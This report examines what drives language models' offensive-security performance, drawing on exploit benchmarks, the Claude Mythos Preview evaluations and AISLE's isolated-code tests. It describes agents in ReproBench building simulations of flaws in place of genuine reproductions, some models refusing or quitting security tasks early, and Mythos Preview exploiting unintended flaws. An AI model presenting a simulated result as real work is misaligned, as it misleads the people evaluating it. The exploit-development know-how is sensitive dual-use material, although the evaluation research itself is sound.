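# What makes language models good at offensive security: reasoning, tools, feedback and training data

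## Security tasks, how they are scored, and what could explain success

Offensive security is the work of finding weaknesses in software and showing what an attacker could do with them. Security researchers do it so that maintainers can fix flaws before attackers use them, while criminals and intelligence services do much the same work for other purposes. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets someone make software do something its security rules forbid. An *exploit* is a working input or program that uses a vulnerability to do something those rules forbid, not just to show that the flaw exists. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers when someone finds it. An *N-day* is a vulnerability that is already public and usually patched, though not on every device.

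Language models, which are trained on very large collections of text and code, can now do a good part of this work. Researchers usually run them as *agents*, meaning that the model repeatedly takes an action, receives the result and chooses its next action. The *harness* (called a scaffold in some sources) is the program that gives the model tools, prompts, memory and limits.

People who work with these systems disagree about where the models' offensive security ability comes from. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, write that Anthropic did not explicitly train its model Claude Mythos Preview for security, and that the skill emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, attributes most of the ability to the system around the model, partly because small, cheap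 models recovered much of the same analysis when he gave them the relevant code in isolation. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* attributes recent gains to a combination of better reasoning, better-curated training data and better harnesses. Anthropic sells the model and Fort's company, AISLE, builds the system, so each has a commercial reason to favour its explanation. Judging between these explanations requires knowing what the tasks involve and what their scores measure.

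### From a codebase to a working exploit

A hypothetical picture viewer can illustrate a buffer overflow, one of the most common memory-safety errors. Each picture file contains a caption, preceded by a number giving the caption's length in bytes. The viewer reserves 64 bytes of memory for the caption, then copies as many bytes as the number specifies without checking whether it exceeds 64. Ordinary pictures cause no trouble, but if the number is 500, the viewer writes 436 bytes past the end of the reserved space, overwriting whatever is next to it in memory.

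The first step is to find that line, and real projects are large. The median codebase among the 920 vulnerabilities in *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) has 1,811 files and 613,227 lines. Carlini and colleagues shortened the search by having the model rate every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to hold an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1 and a file that parses raw data from the internet gets a 5, so the caption code would rate high.

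Recognising the flaw is a different skill. Someone looking at the right function must notice that the length comes from the file, which an attacker may have supplied, and that the code doesn't check the length before copying.

The suspicion may still be wrong, since an earlier function may reject long captions. To test it, the researcher makes a picture with an overlong caption, opens it in the viewer and watches what happens. An input that demonstrates the flaw in this way is called a proof of concept. A *crash oracle* is a tool that automatically and reliably reports whether an input has caused a memory error, so the researcher doesn't have to guess. The usual kind is a sanitizer, which uses checks that the compiler adds to the program. These checks stop the program with an error report when it accesses memory it should not.

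A bug's severity depends on where the code runs. The caption bug may be a nuisance on one person's laptop, but it could be serious in a web service that makes thumbnails of whatever strangers upload.

The last stage is building an exploit. A crash shows only that bytes ended up in the wrong place, whereas an exploit must use them to control what the program does, despite defences designed to prevent that. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes this stage as reasoning about a running program's memory, adapting to what happens, and sustaining progress over a long task. Many vulnerabilities never become working exploits. For example, Claude Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in the video library FFmpeg that lets an attacker write a few bytes out of bounds, but Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

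A researcher working on an N-day can skip much of this, because the public description or the patch already points to the flaw. So two agents that both "exploit real vulnerabilities" may have done very different amounts of work.

### How researchers score the work

The simplest test is a multiple-choice question, such as one about which check the caption code lacks. *KaliBench* (2026) lists seven security benchmarks that consist mainly of multiple-choice or short-answer questions. These benchmarks measure what a model has learned about security, but not whether it could find the missing check in 600,000 lines of code. That is presumably why the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses both a multiple-choice test and tasks where the model can run commands and programs.

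Tests on labelled code come closer to the recognition stage. The model is given a function and labels it vulnerable or safe. Sensitivity is the share of vulnerable code that the model flags, and specificity is the share of safe code that it correctly calls safe. Suppose a test holds 100 vulnerable functions and the patched version of each. A model that labels every function vulnerable has perfect sensitivity, zero specificity and 50% accuracy, but it can't distinguish vulnerable code from safe code. *From Lab to Reality* (2025) credits a pair only when the model labels both functions correctly, so the same model scores zero.

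The labels in vulnerability datasets are unreliable. Dataset builders commonly take a commit that fixed a vulnerability and label the code before it as vulnerable and the code after it as secure. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) identifies this method as a source of noise, because security patches often also change functions that were not vulnerable. *VulValidate* (2026) describes an attempt to trigger the supposed flaw in all 35,849 functions that three widely used datasets mark as vulnerable. After conflicting labels were corrected and exact duplicates removed, 15,890 distinct confirmed functions remained. Duplicates explain only part of that drop. With corrected labels, all five detectors tested got lower F1 scores (a measure that combines missed flaws and false alarms) on both datasets used for the comparison.

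A *capture-the-flag task*, or CTF, is a security puzzle that the player solves by recovering a hidden string, the flag. Cybench, one of the two test sets used in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), has 40 professional-level CTFs. Scoring is automatic and hard to dispute. But each puzzle is designed to have a solution, while real code may contain no exploitable flaw.

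Scores on these tasks often come as *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If every attempt has the same independent chance p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

and a model that succeeds 10% of the time reaches about 65% in ten attempts. The formula misleads when tasks differ. A model that always solves one task in ten and never solves the rest also succeeds in 10% of single attempts, yet its pass@10 is still 10%. The two models would look identical on a table of single-attempt scores.

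The standard measure for confirmation is a reproduced crash. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,507 old vulnerabilities from 188 projects and requires an input that triggers a sanitizer crash in the version before the patch but not in the version after it. In the picture viewer, the long caption must crash the old program but not the repaired one; a file that crashes both has probably triggered a different flaw. The benchmark has four levels of help, and a score means little unless the reader knows which level was used. At level 0 the agent gets only the code. Level 1, the main setting, adds a written description of the flaw, level 2 adds the trace of a known crash, and level 3 adds the patch.

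A crash is good evidence of a memory error but of few other flaws. A login page that lets in a visitor without a password, for example, keeps running normally. *ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore required different evidence for different classes of flaw in the software of routers and similar devices: a crash for a buffer overflow, a visible side effect for an injected command, and access without credentials for an authentication bypass. It gave the agents only the vulnerability's public identifier and scored six phases separately, from gathering information to triggering the flaw. In 45.3% of runs, the agents built a simulation of the flaw instead of using the real device software. Only 8 of 150 pairings of a model with a vulnerability ended in a genuine reproduction. A looser scoring rule might well have counted some of the simulations as successes.

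Severity ratings have no such oracle, so they are usually compared with human judgement. Carlini and colleagues had professional reviewers check 198 reports, and the reviewers gave the same rating as Claude in 89% of them and came within one level in 98%. However, Anthropic sends reviewers the bugs already rated most severe, and agreement is more likely if most of the sample is at the top of the scale.

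A working exploit is the most demanding thing to score. Each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks starts from an input that already triggers the flaw, so the agent doesn't have to search for, recognize or confirm it. The agent must run code that the target's security rules forbid and retrieve a secret flag. A second agent reads the record to check that the exploit used the intended vulnerability and did not copy a public exploit. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, of which 157 counted; in the other 69 cases it got in through a different flaw. The larger number is probably more relevant to someone worried about attackers, but the smaller one is the right measure of the narrower skill of exploiting a given flaw.

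ExploitBench gives partial credit through 16 separately checked capabilities, from reaching the flaw to taking full control of the process. Partial credit is useful because the last stage is much harder than the earlier ones. In *CyberBinGym* (2026), agents receive a program before and after its patch, without source code. The strongest agent recovers the flaw in 88% of tasks but exploits it in 20%.

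### Four possible sources of success

General reasoning and coding skill is the most obvious possible explanation for success. Tracing the caption's length through a dozen functions and working out that 500 bytes will not fit in 64 takes the same abilities as ordinary debugging.

Tools could also explain success, even if the model itself is no better. A debugger shows the state of a running program, and a crash oracle checks whether a suspected bug is real.

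Adapting to feedback is easy to confuse with having tools, because the feedback usually arrives through them. Suppose the viewer rejects the first test picture because of a faulty header. An agent that adapts reads the error message, repairs the header and tries again, while another agent with the same tools could send ten more pictures with the same fault. A results table lists ten attempts the same way whether or not the agent used the feedback.

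The remaining candidate is training data, and here the phrase "it was in the training data" covers three situations.

- *Instance recall* means solving a task by remembering that particular task, vulnerability or solution. The model has, say, read the public report on this picture viewer.
- Recall of a closely similar flaw is looser. The report was about another viewer, whose programmer had copied the same caption code from the same library. The model matches the pattern and gets the right answer for a program it has never met.
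- *Domain knowledge* consists of general facts about vulnerability classes, techniques and systems, learned from training data and usable on new tasks. The model has learned that a program must check lengths in files from strangers, and applies this to code unlike any it has read.

Only instance recall makes a score clearly misleading, because a model that remembers the specific task would fail on a new one of equal difficulty. Using domain knowledge isn't cheating, since human experts learn the same material from textbooks. Recall of similar flaws falls between the two. It would find many real vulnerabilities, because programmers repeat each other's mistakes and copy each other's code, but it would fail on a new kind of flaw.

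*Generalisation* means success on a task whose solution was not in the training data. This includes success through domain knowledge or recall of a similar flaw, so a study that rules out instance recall has not yet shown much originality. The *training cutoff* is the date after which nothing is supposed to have entered the training data. Testing on tasks published after the cutoff helps rule out instance recall but does little to rule out the other two explanations, because a flaw disclosed last week may closely resemble one from 2015.

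*Contamination* is the presence of test tasks or their solutions in the training data. It does not prove that the model used them. Fort describes a well-known snippet that is "almost certainly in the training set" but that many large models still misread. Contamination is still a serious concern, and Carlini and colleagues turned to zero-days because of it. With known vulnerabilities, they could not easily tell a new ability from a remembered answer.

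### Why shares of credit need not sum to 100%

Assigning each source a percentage of success is difficult because the sources' effects depend on one another. For example, a debugger helps only if the model has access to it and can interpret its output. The invented success rates below show how this affects the arithmetic.

| Invented figures | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 10% | 15% |
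| Strong model | 20% | 60% |

Tools add 5 points for the weak model and 40 for the strong one, so their effect depends on the model. Starting from the weak model without tools, adding only the tools raises the score by 5 points and switching only the model raises it by 10, which together explain 30% of the 50-point gap between the worst cell and the best. Starting from the strong model with tools, removing only the tools lowers the score by 40 points and switching only the model lowers it by 45, which together explain 170%. Both calculations are correct. They differ because 35 points appear only when the strong model and the tools are combined, and arithmetic alone can't determine how to divide those points between the two.

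Epidemiologists have dealt with this problem for decades. In *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, Levine (2006) points out that the shares of a disease attributed to individual causes usually sum to more than 100%, because removing any one of several joint causes would have prevented the case. The same heart attack may be attributable to both high blood pressure and high cholesterol. Levine advises asking about a specific intervention, which also works well for language models. We can measure how far a model's score falls when we take away its debugger, whereas there is no good answer to how much of its success is due to tools.

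In the invented table, tools help the strong model more. In real studies, stronger models sometimes benefit more and sometimes less. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in two harnesses on ordinary software engineering tasks. The more elaborate harness mainly made up for weaker models on routine bug repair, but only the more capable models could use it reliably on open-ended tasks. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) had predicted that better models would depend less on their harness, but found that the most capable Anthropic model gained the most on the harder of two levels of general assistant tasks. Neither study concerns security, but they are reason enough to distrust any single figure for how much a harness helps.

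The direct way to see such effects is to run every model with every harness on the same tasks, as *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) does for scientific work. This quickly gets expensive, so most researchers settle for an *ablation*, which removes or changes one component and holds the rest fixed, or a comparison that isolates one source less cleanly. The main designs are these.

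| Design | What it varies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison between models | The model, on the same tasks | Models differ in size, training data and security training all at once |
| Tests of single steps | The stage of work that the model faces | Isolating the right code gives away part of the answer |
| Changes to tools or harness | What the model can use | The effect may hold only for the models tested |
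| Changes to feedback or budget | What the agent learns between attempts, and how many it gets | Extra attempts bring luck as well as learning |
| Changes to training | What the model learns from | New data can alter knowledge, reasoning and habits together |
| Tasks before and after the cutoff | When the vulnerability became public | Newer tasks may differ in difficulty, and similar older flaws remain in the data |
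| Rewritten, generated or private tasks | Whether the model could have met the task before | Rewriting can change the difficulty, and outsiders cannot check private tasks |
| Searches for unknown vulnerabilities | The target, which has no published answer | Nobody knows how many flaws the agent missed, and model, harness and spending act together |

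## Comparing models: does general ability predict security ability?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Carlini and colleagues attributed its security skills to general improvements, not explicit training. They said the same improvements made the model better at both patching and exploiting vulnerabilities. If general ability is what matters, a model's security scores should rise about as fast as its other scores. Security scores far above the rest would need a further explanation, such as training aimed at security.

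### From Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview

Carlini and colleagues mainly compare Mythos Preview with an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had found a set of vulnerabilities in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. It then succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to turn them into exploits. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits and partly succeeded in 29 more attempts. Because Opus 4.6 had already found the vulnerabilities, this experiment measures only exploit building.

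Both models attacked a target that imitated one Firefox process and lacked the full browser's sandbox (a barrier that contains a process after an attacker has taken it over) and other defences. *Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises a write-up by Rob Wiblin for quoting the success rates as 1% and 72% without mentioning this. The criticism is fair, because the rates are weak evidence about the danger to someone browsing the web. They still show a difference between the models, since both faced the same weakened target.

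The other comparison also tests the search for flaws. It uses about a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously tests open-source software by feeding it unusual inputs. Anthropic gave each model one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points and graded the worst crash from tier 1 (a basic crash) to tier 5 (full control over what the program does next). The older Opus 4.6 and its smaller relative Sonnet 4.6 each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases, tier 2 about 100 times and tier 3 once, and neither reached tier 5. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, a little over twice as many as either older model, along with a handful at tiers 3 and 4 and ten at tier 5.

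Anthropic ran and graded both tests. ExploitGym is more independent because academics designed it, although two Anthropic employees are among its authors and Anthropic ran the trials of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Of its 898 tasks, 520 come from ordinary programs, 185 from V8 (the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome) and 193 from the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). The agent starts each task with a known flaw and has one two-hour attempt, with the target's standard defences switched off. Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful tasks with the defences switched on.

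| Model | Exploits of the intended flaw | Exploits of any flaw | Intended exploits with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 11 | 0 |

Mythos Preview scores ten times as high as Opus 4.6 on the strict count and six times as high on the loose one. A perfect score of 898 is impossible because some of the flaws can't be exploited. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the benchmark's creators privately put the share of exploitable flaws at 60–70%. On that estimate, Mythos Preview exploited about a quarter of the exploitable flaws.

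Scores on this benchmark depend on how long a model keeps trying and whether it refuses tasks, as well as on its ability. Opus 4.7 is newer than Opus 4.6 but scored half as much. Wang and colleagues read its records and found that it often stopped early after concluding that the flaw was unexploitable. It averaged 14 minutes per task, against 67 for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds, and GLM-5.1 refused 23.

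This makes a small disagreement between the sources more important than it looks. Cheng and colleagues say that all models had identical prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues say that Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions. That file is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap, but a model that gives up after 14 minutes might gain a lot from being told to continue, so the comparison is less clean than it looks in the table.

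The models also don't differ along a single scale. GPT-5.5 exploited 22 kernel flaws and Mythos Preview only 12, although Mythos Preview did better on the other two groups. Both models succeeded on 91 tasks, while Mythos Preview alone succeeded on 56 and GPT-5.5 alone on 26. Some of that difference is luck, since each model had one attempt per task. Still, a single number for general ability would have predicted that Mythos Preview would lead on the kernel too.

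### How a modest gain can look like a leap

The increase from 2 exploits to 181 may not need a special cause, because an exploit succeeds only if every step in a long series succeeds. Suppose an exploit needs 20 steps and a model gets each one right with the same independent probability p. Its success rate is then p^20, which is about 1% at p = 80%, 12% at 90%, and 67% at 98%. A fairly modest improvement at each step can therefore raise the success rate from almost zero to more than half. Real steps aren't independent, and a good agent can retry a failed step, but any task with a long chain of steps and an all-or-nothing score will behave somewhat like this.

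The OSS-Fuzz results fit this arithmetic, with scores roughly doubling at the lowest levels and jumping from zero at the highest. Private tests by the security company Irregular show the same pattern. Scores on its easy and medium tasks improved steadily over 18 months. On its hard tasks, which require chaining several vulnerabilities together, the best models scored near zero until mid-2025 and then rose to about 60% by late autumn. Irregular changed its harnesses as well as its models during that time, so the jump isn't all due to the models.

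Mythos Preview may be only modestly better than Opus 4.6 in general ability. Individual benchmarks usually become too easy within one to three years, so Epoch AI combines many of them into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Opus 4.6 scores 155.2 on it. Epoch AI had no official score for Mythos Preview in May 2026, when the blog post *How good is Mythos?* estimated it at about 160.4 from published benchmark results. The best score on the index has recently risen by 14 points a year, so a five-point gap equals between four and five months of progress at that rate. Yet Mythos Preview scored ten times as high as Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym.

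We would expect a jump like this if Anthropic's explanation were right, but also if Anthropic had trained the model on security tasks and improved each step that way. To tell these explanations apart, we need to know whether security scores have diverged from general scores over time.

### Security trends and general trends

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of the security tasks a model can complete by how long a human expert would need for them. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported a February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The previous estimate, from November 2025, was eight months. The change raises the implied growth in task length from 2.8 times a year to 5.9 times. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend.

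The general index has been steadier. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This is consistent with task length doubling at regular intervals, since that is also a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If the doubling time kept getting shorter while the index kept the same slope, that would suggest security ability is improving faster than general ability.

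There are reasons not to conclude this yet. AISI compares its result with data from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of the software engineering tasks models can complete. By AISI's calculation, that length has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. So until February 2026, models were improving at security about as fast as at ordinary programming, as we would expect if the general-ability explanation is right. The newest models may have changed that. Adding Mythos Preview to the METR data shortens the doubling time only from 4.2 to 4 months, whereas AISI describes both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as substantially above the security trend. But AISI can't measure how far above, because its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI had also capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens (the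 chunks of text that a model reads and writes), because without the cap success rates were too high to calculate a task length.

By published estimates, Mythos Preview was further ahead of Anthropic's own trend in general ability than of the trend across all companies. Anthropic fits its trend only to its own models, using a version of the ECI built from a different set of benchmarks. *How good is Mythos?* calculates that the model was five to seven months ahead of that trend. Against the best models from all companies, the same post puts it about one month ahead, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. Changing a few of the benchmarks raises this estimate to two months, with a range of 0.3 to 4.5. Ramez Naam also concluded that the model breaks only Anthropic's own trend, because Claude models had previously trailed OpenAI's and now narrowly led them. *Claude Mythos #3* reports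 Naam's analysis and notes that Ryan Greenblatt disputes whether the analysis is meaningful.

The comparison across companies is more useful here, because a company that catches up with its competitors will show a leap on its own chart even if the field has moved at its usual speed. The estimate of two months may even be too high, since it relies on SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, and Mythos Preview may have memorised some of the solutions.

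Estimates differ more on security tests. *How good is Mythos?* pooled the available results and found Mythos Preview less than a month ahead of trend and GPT-5.5 slightly further ahead. A month later, Epoch AI built a separate index from about fifteen security benchmarks and found Mythos Preview seven months ahead (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

Much of the gap between these analyses comes from which results were available to each. ExploitGym and ExploitBench, which are hard enough to separate the best models, came too late for the May post, as did AISI's results for the stronger version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners received. Earlier tests used a preliminary version, which really was close to GPT-5.5.

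The remaining dispute is about CyberGym. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, both close to the trend. *How good is Mythos?* presents this as the strongest evidence against a large jump, on the grounds that CyberGym is a good test with room for higher scores. Epoch AI thinks the benchmark is essentially saturated. It found that about 5% of the tasks have descriptions too vague to identify the right flaw, and it suspects that unclear instructions lower scores further. If Epoch AI is right, two models can have nearly equal scores on CyberGym and still differ greatly in ability.

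Epoch AI's estimate is the better one for exploit building because it includes the harder tests and the version of the model that people used. It is less informative about finding vulnerabilities, because most of the fifteen benchmarks measure exploit building. Epoch AI considers it unclear how much better Mythos Preview is at finding them.

Mythos Preview was perhaps one or two months ahead of the field in general ability and about seven months ahead on a security index weighted towards exploits. If general ability fully explained security ability, those figures should be closer together, but their ranges overlap, so this is suggestive at best. The gap could also arise because exploits depend heavily on one part of general ability, such as working for hours without losing track of the task, that the general index gives little weight. ExploitGym offers some support for this. When Wang and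 colleagues extended the time limit to six hours, Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes, with roughly 15 exploits, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes well beyond the second hour. That fits the "autonomy" in Anthropic's explanation, but a model could also learn to keep working productively for hours from long practice on security tasks.

### Knowledge questions and practical work

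*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) tests security knowledge with question sets and practical skill with hands-on challenges, treating them as separate categories. The results of other studies suggest that this separation is sensible, because quiz scores don't reliably predict which models can write exploits.

*CyberCertBench* (2026) tested models on questions from professional certification exams and older security quizzes, and found that larger models generally know more about security. But two of the older quizzes have become too easy. Even small models score close to 100% on the easy and medium questions of CyberMetric80 and the computer security part of MMLU, a widely used general knowledge test. Scores this close together can't predict a range from 4 exploits to 157.

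Specialised training can also help small models score well on security quizzes. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) describes CyberPal 2.0, a family of small models with extra security training. On multiple-choice questions about attackers and their methods, the version with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) beat the much larger general models Mistral Large and DeepSeek-V3. The versions with 14 and 20 billion parameters beat OpenAI's reasoning model o1. The questions involve no practical work, so we can't infer from these scores that the small models write better exploits than o1.

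Even quiz scores need careful comparison, because two papers that report a SecBench score may have tested their models on largely different questions. SecBench's creators report 47,910 questions but released only 3,000, and *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of eight security benchmarks, used only the 661 multiple-choice questions in English.

The security company Forescout ran the same practical tasks a year apart, which looks like a more direct measure of progress. Two of the four small tasks involve finding the flaw in a short piece of code, and the other two involve writing an exploit for a simple practice program. Between February and April 2025, Forescout tested more than 50 models. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMs Fall Short in Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation* reports that 48% failed one flaw-finding task and 55% failed the other, and Forescout reports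 that 93% failed at exploit development. In 2026 Forescout tested eight models. All eight found both flaws, four built the simpler exploit, and two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, also built the harder one.

These percentages exaggerate how much the models improved. The 2025 group included hobbyist models and models advertised to criminals, many of them weak, whereas Forescout chose the 2026 group from updated versions of the previous year's best and from high scorers on other benchmarks. The method also changed. In 2025 a researcher chatted with the model and carried out its exploit instructions by hand, while in 2026 the model worked as an agent with a command line and analysis tools.

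The switch to agents didn't always help. Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced the harder exploit in 2025 with a researcher's assistance, but its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, failed to do so alone. Forescout saw that small command errors led the newer model off its plan, and no one was there to steer it back. GPT-5.3-Codex refused both exploit tasks, and Forescout counted the refusals as failures. Forescout measured the progress of whole systems, including their tools and their rules about what to refuse.

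Forescout also tested the eight models on an old version of OpenNDS, which runs the login pages of public Wi-Fi networks. Its researchers already knew of serious flaws in that version. Kimi K2.5 had matched Opus 4.6 on all four small tasks, but it reported only false alarms in five runs on OpenNDS. DeepSeek V3.2, which had failed at the simpler exploit, found a real flaw in one of its five runs, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in three. Even within security, success on short exercises was evidently a poor guide to success on a real codebase.

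Recall of public reports may have contributed to the OpenNDS results. Four of the five successful runs across all models found a flaw that had been publicly known since 2023. The models also placed the overflow in the same region of memory as the public description does, while Forescout's own analysis placed it in a different one. Forescout suggests that the description may be the source of the discrepancy. The fifth run found a previously unreported flaw, which recall of a public report can't explain.

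### What finished models can't tell us about their training

Newer models usually combine more computing power, more carefully chosen training data and better training methods, so we can learn very little from a correlation between security scores and a general index. Among schoolchildren, shoe size predicts reading ability because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons. Similarly, almost any two abilities of language models will correlate if we compare models from 2024 with models from 2026. Comparing models that have the same general score but trained on different amounts of security material would be more informative, but companies rarely publish enough information for this.

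A model's release date is an imperfect guide to its ability. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, and it succeeded in 36.7% of runs on CyScenarioBench, a test by Irregular in which an agent must carry out a complete multi-stage attack. Epoch AI lists 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. The 12.6-point gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 is larger than the 7.5-point gap between the two Mythos generations. Outsiders can't tell from the scores alone whether this reflects model size, training data or something else.

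A more controlled experiment would run one model at several reasoning settings, which change how much it reasons before acting but not its training. If exploit scores rose steeply with the setting, that would be good evidence that reasoning matters, since the model's security knowledge would be the same at every setting. ExploitGym's, Anthropic's and Forescout's comparisons are all between different models.

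AISI tested two checkpoints, or saved versions, of Mythos Preview on tasks including taking over two simulated company networks. The earlier checkpoint took over the easier network in three of ten attempts and never took over the harder one. The later checkpoint took over the easier network in six of ten attempts and the harder one in three of ten. The samples are small, but they show that a model's security ability can change noticeably while its name stays the same. Outsiders can't tell why it changed here, because they don't know what Anthropic did between the two versions.

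The same problem affects the statement that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for security. Read literally, it means only that Anthropic made no deliberate effort to teach these skills. The training data could still have been full of bug reports, security patches and published exploits, which any large collection of code and text will contain. The programming exercises used in training may also have included finding memory errors, which is a normal part of a programmer's work and most of what the OSS-Fuzz test requires.

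Carlini and colleagues credit language models with "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs" as well as intelligence and thoroughness. They also report that when they asked Mythos Preview to exploit a set of known Linux vulnerabilities, it referred to published walkthroughs in a few cases. Their explanation is therefore compatible with domain knowledge contributing a lot, and with the model recalling published solutions in those few cases.

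Only Anthropic can check the claim about training against its records. The public also has to trust its account of the model's general advance. *Claude Mythos #3* quotes Anthropic as saying that its most direct evidence about the source of that advance is also what it is "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details are sensitive. Anthropic says it gave external reviewers more detail.

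## Testing single steps of the work

Comparisons between finished models show which one does better, but they usually don't show which part of the work it does better. To find that out, a researcher can give a model part of the solution and see whether it manages the rest. In the picture-viewer example, we could show a model only the function that copies the caption and ask whether that code is safe.

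### Taking away the description

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of how much a description of a flaw helps an agent exploit it. The test covered 15 public vulnerabilities, most of them in web applications. ("One-day" is the paper's term for an N-day that the target hasn't patched yet.) The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, had five attempts at each. It exploited 13 of the 15 when given the public description of the flaw, but only one without it. GPT-3.5 and eight open models exploited none, even with the description.

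The description probably helped GPT-4 exploit the flaws as well as find them. Without any description, GPT-4 still identified the right flaw in 5 of the 15 cases, but it exploited only one of those five. If finding the flaw had been the only obstacle, it should have exploited about four. The description may have kept the agent from wasting effort on other kinds of attack, and it may also have given the agent something to look up on the web. Recall from training explains less, because 11 of the 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's training cutoff, and GPT-4 exploited nine of those with the description.

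### AISLE's tests on isolated code

In April 2026, within days of the Mythos Preview announcement, Fort tested eight models, mostly small and cheap, on two of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased. He gave them just the relevant code and some explanation of what it does, which is much more help than a description. Each model answered in a single call, without tools or any way to run the code.

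The first flaw was in FreeBSD, an operating system used mainly on servers. Like the caption bug, it involves an unchecked length, but here the length arrives in a network message. All eight models found it, including GPT-OSS-20b, which uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. Fort had told the models in the prompt that the length came from the network, which is half of what someone needs to notice to find the flaw.

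The second flaw had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years. The code compares sequence numbers that wrap round to zero after reaching their maximum, and certain values pass two checks that should be mutually exclusive. Fort graded GPT-OSS-120b A+ for recovering the whole chain of reasoning and Kimi K2 A- for recovering most of it. The other six models got grades from B+ down to F, even though the prompt suggested that they consider wraparound. The F went to Qwen3 32B, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw correctly but declared the OpenBSD code robust.

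Fort also tested more than 25 models for false positives with a short Java program that seems to put a user's input into a database query but discards the input and uses fixed text. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro detected this in all three of their runs, DeepSeek R1 in all four and GPT-OSS-20b in its only run. Many large models failed, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and most of Anthropic's.

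Fort describes this result as close to inverse scaling, meaning that smaller models did better. His full results fit that description only partly, since small models such as GPT-4.1 Nano and Gemma 4 31B failed and Claude Opus 4.6 passed. He writes that every Anthropic model up to Opus 4.5 failed, but his list marks three of them as partly or borderline correct. A better predictor may be whether a model reasons at length before answering, as o3, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro do and GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 don't. GPT-OSS-120b is one exception, since it reasons at length but got the exercise wrong.

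Finally, Fort asked about exploiting the FreeBSD flaw, after telling the models which of the system's defences didn't apply. All seven models whose answers he graded named a suitable general technique. He then told the models that the attack was too large for the available space, an obstacle Mythos Preview had overcome in its own exploit. None of the models proposed Mythos Preview's solution. Several proposed alternatives that Fort considered plausible, but he didn't run any of them, so the test doesn't show that the models could produce a working exploit.

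### The patched version and the cost of false alarms

After Fort published, Chase Brower pointed out on X that GPT-OSS-20b also reported a vulnerability in the patched version of the FreeBSD function. Fort then ran six models three times each on both versions.

| Model | Flagged the vulnerable version | Flagged the patched version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
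| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| All six | 18 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

The models flagged the vulnerable code every time but correctly judged the patched code safe only 33% of the time. The most common argument for flagging the patched code was that a negative length could get past the new check, but the variable can't hold negative numbers. Three of the six models gave the same answer to both versions every time, so their correct answers on the vulnerable version aren't evidence that they understood the flaw.

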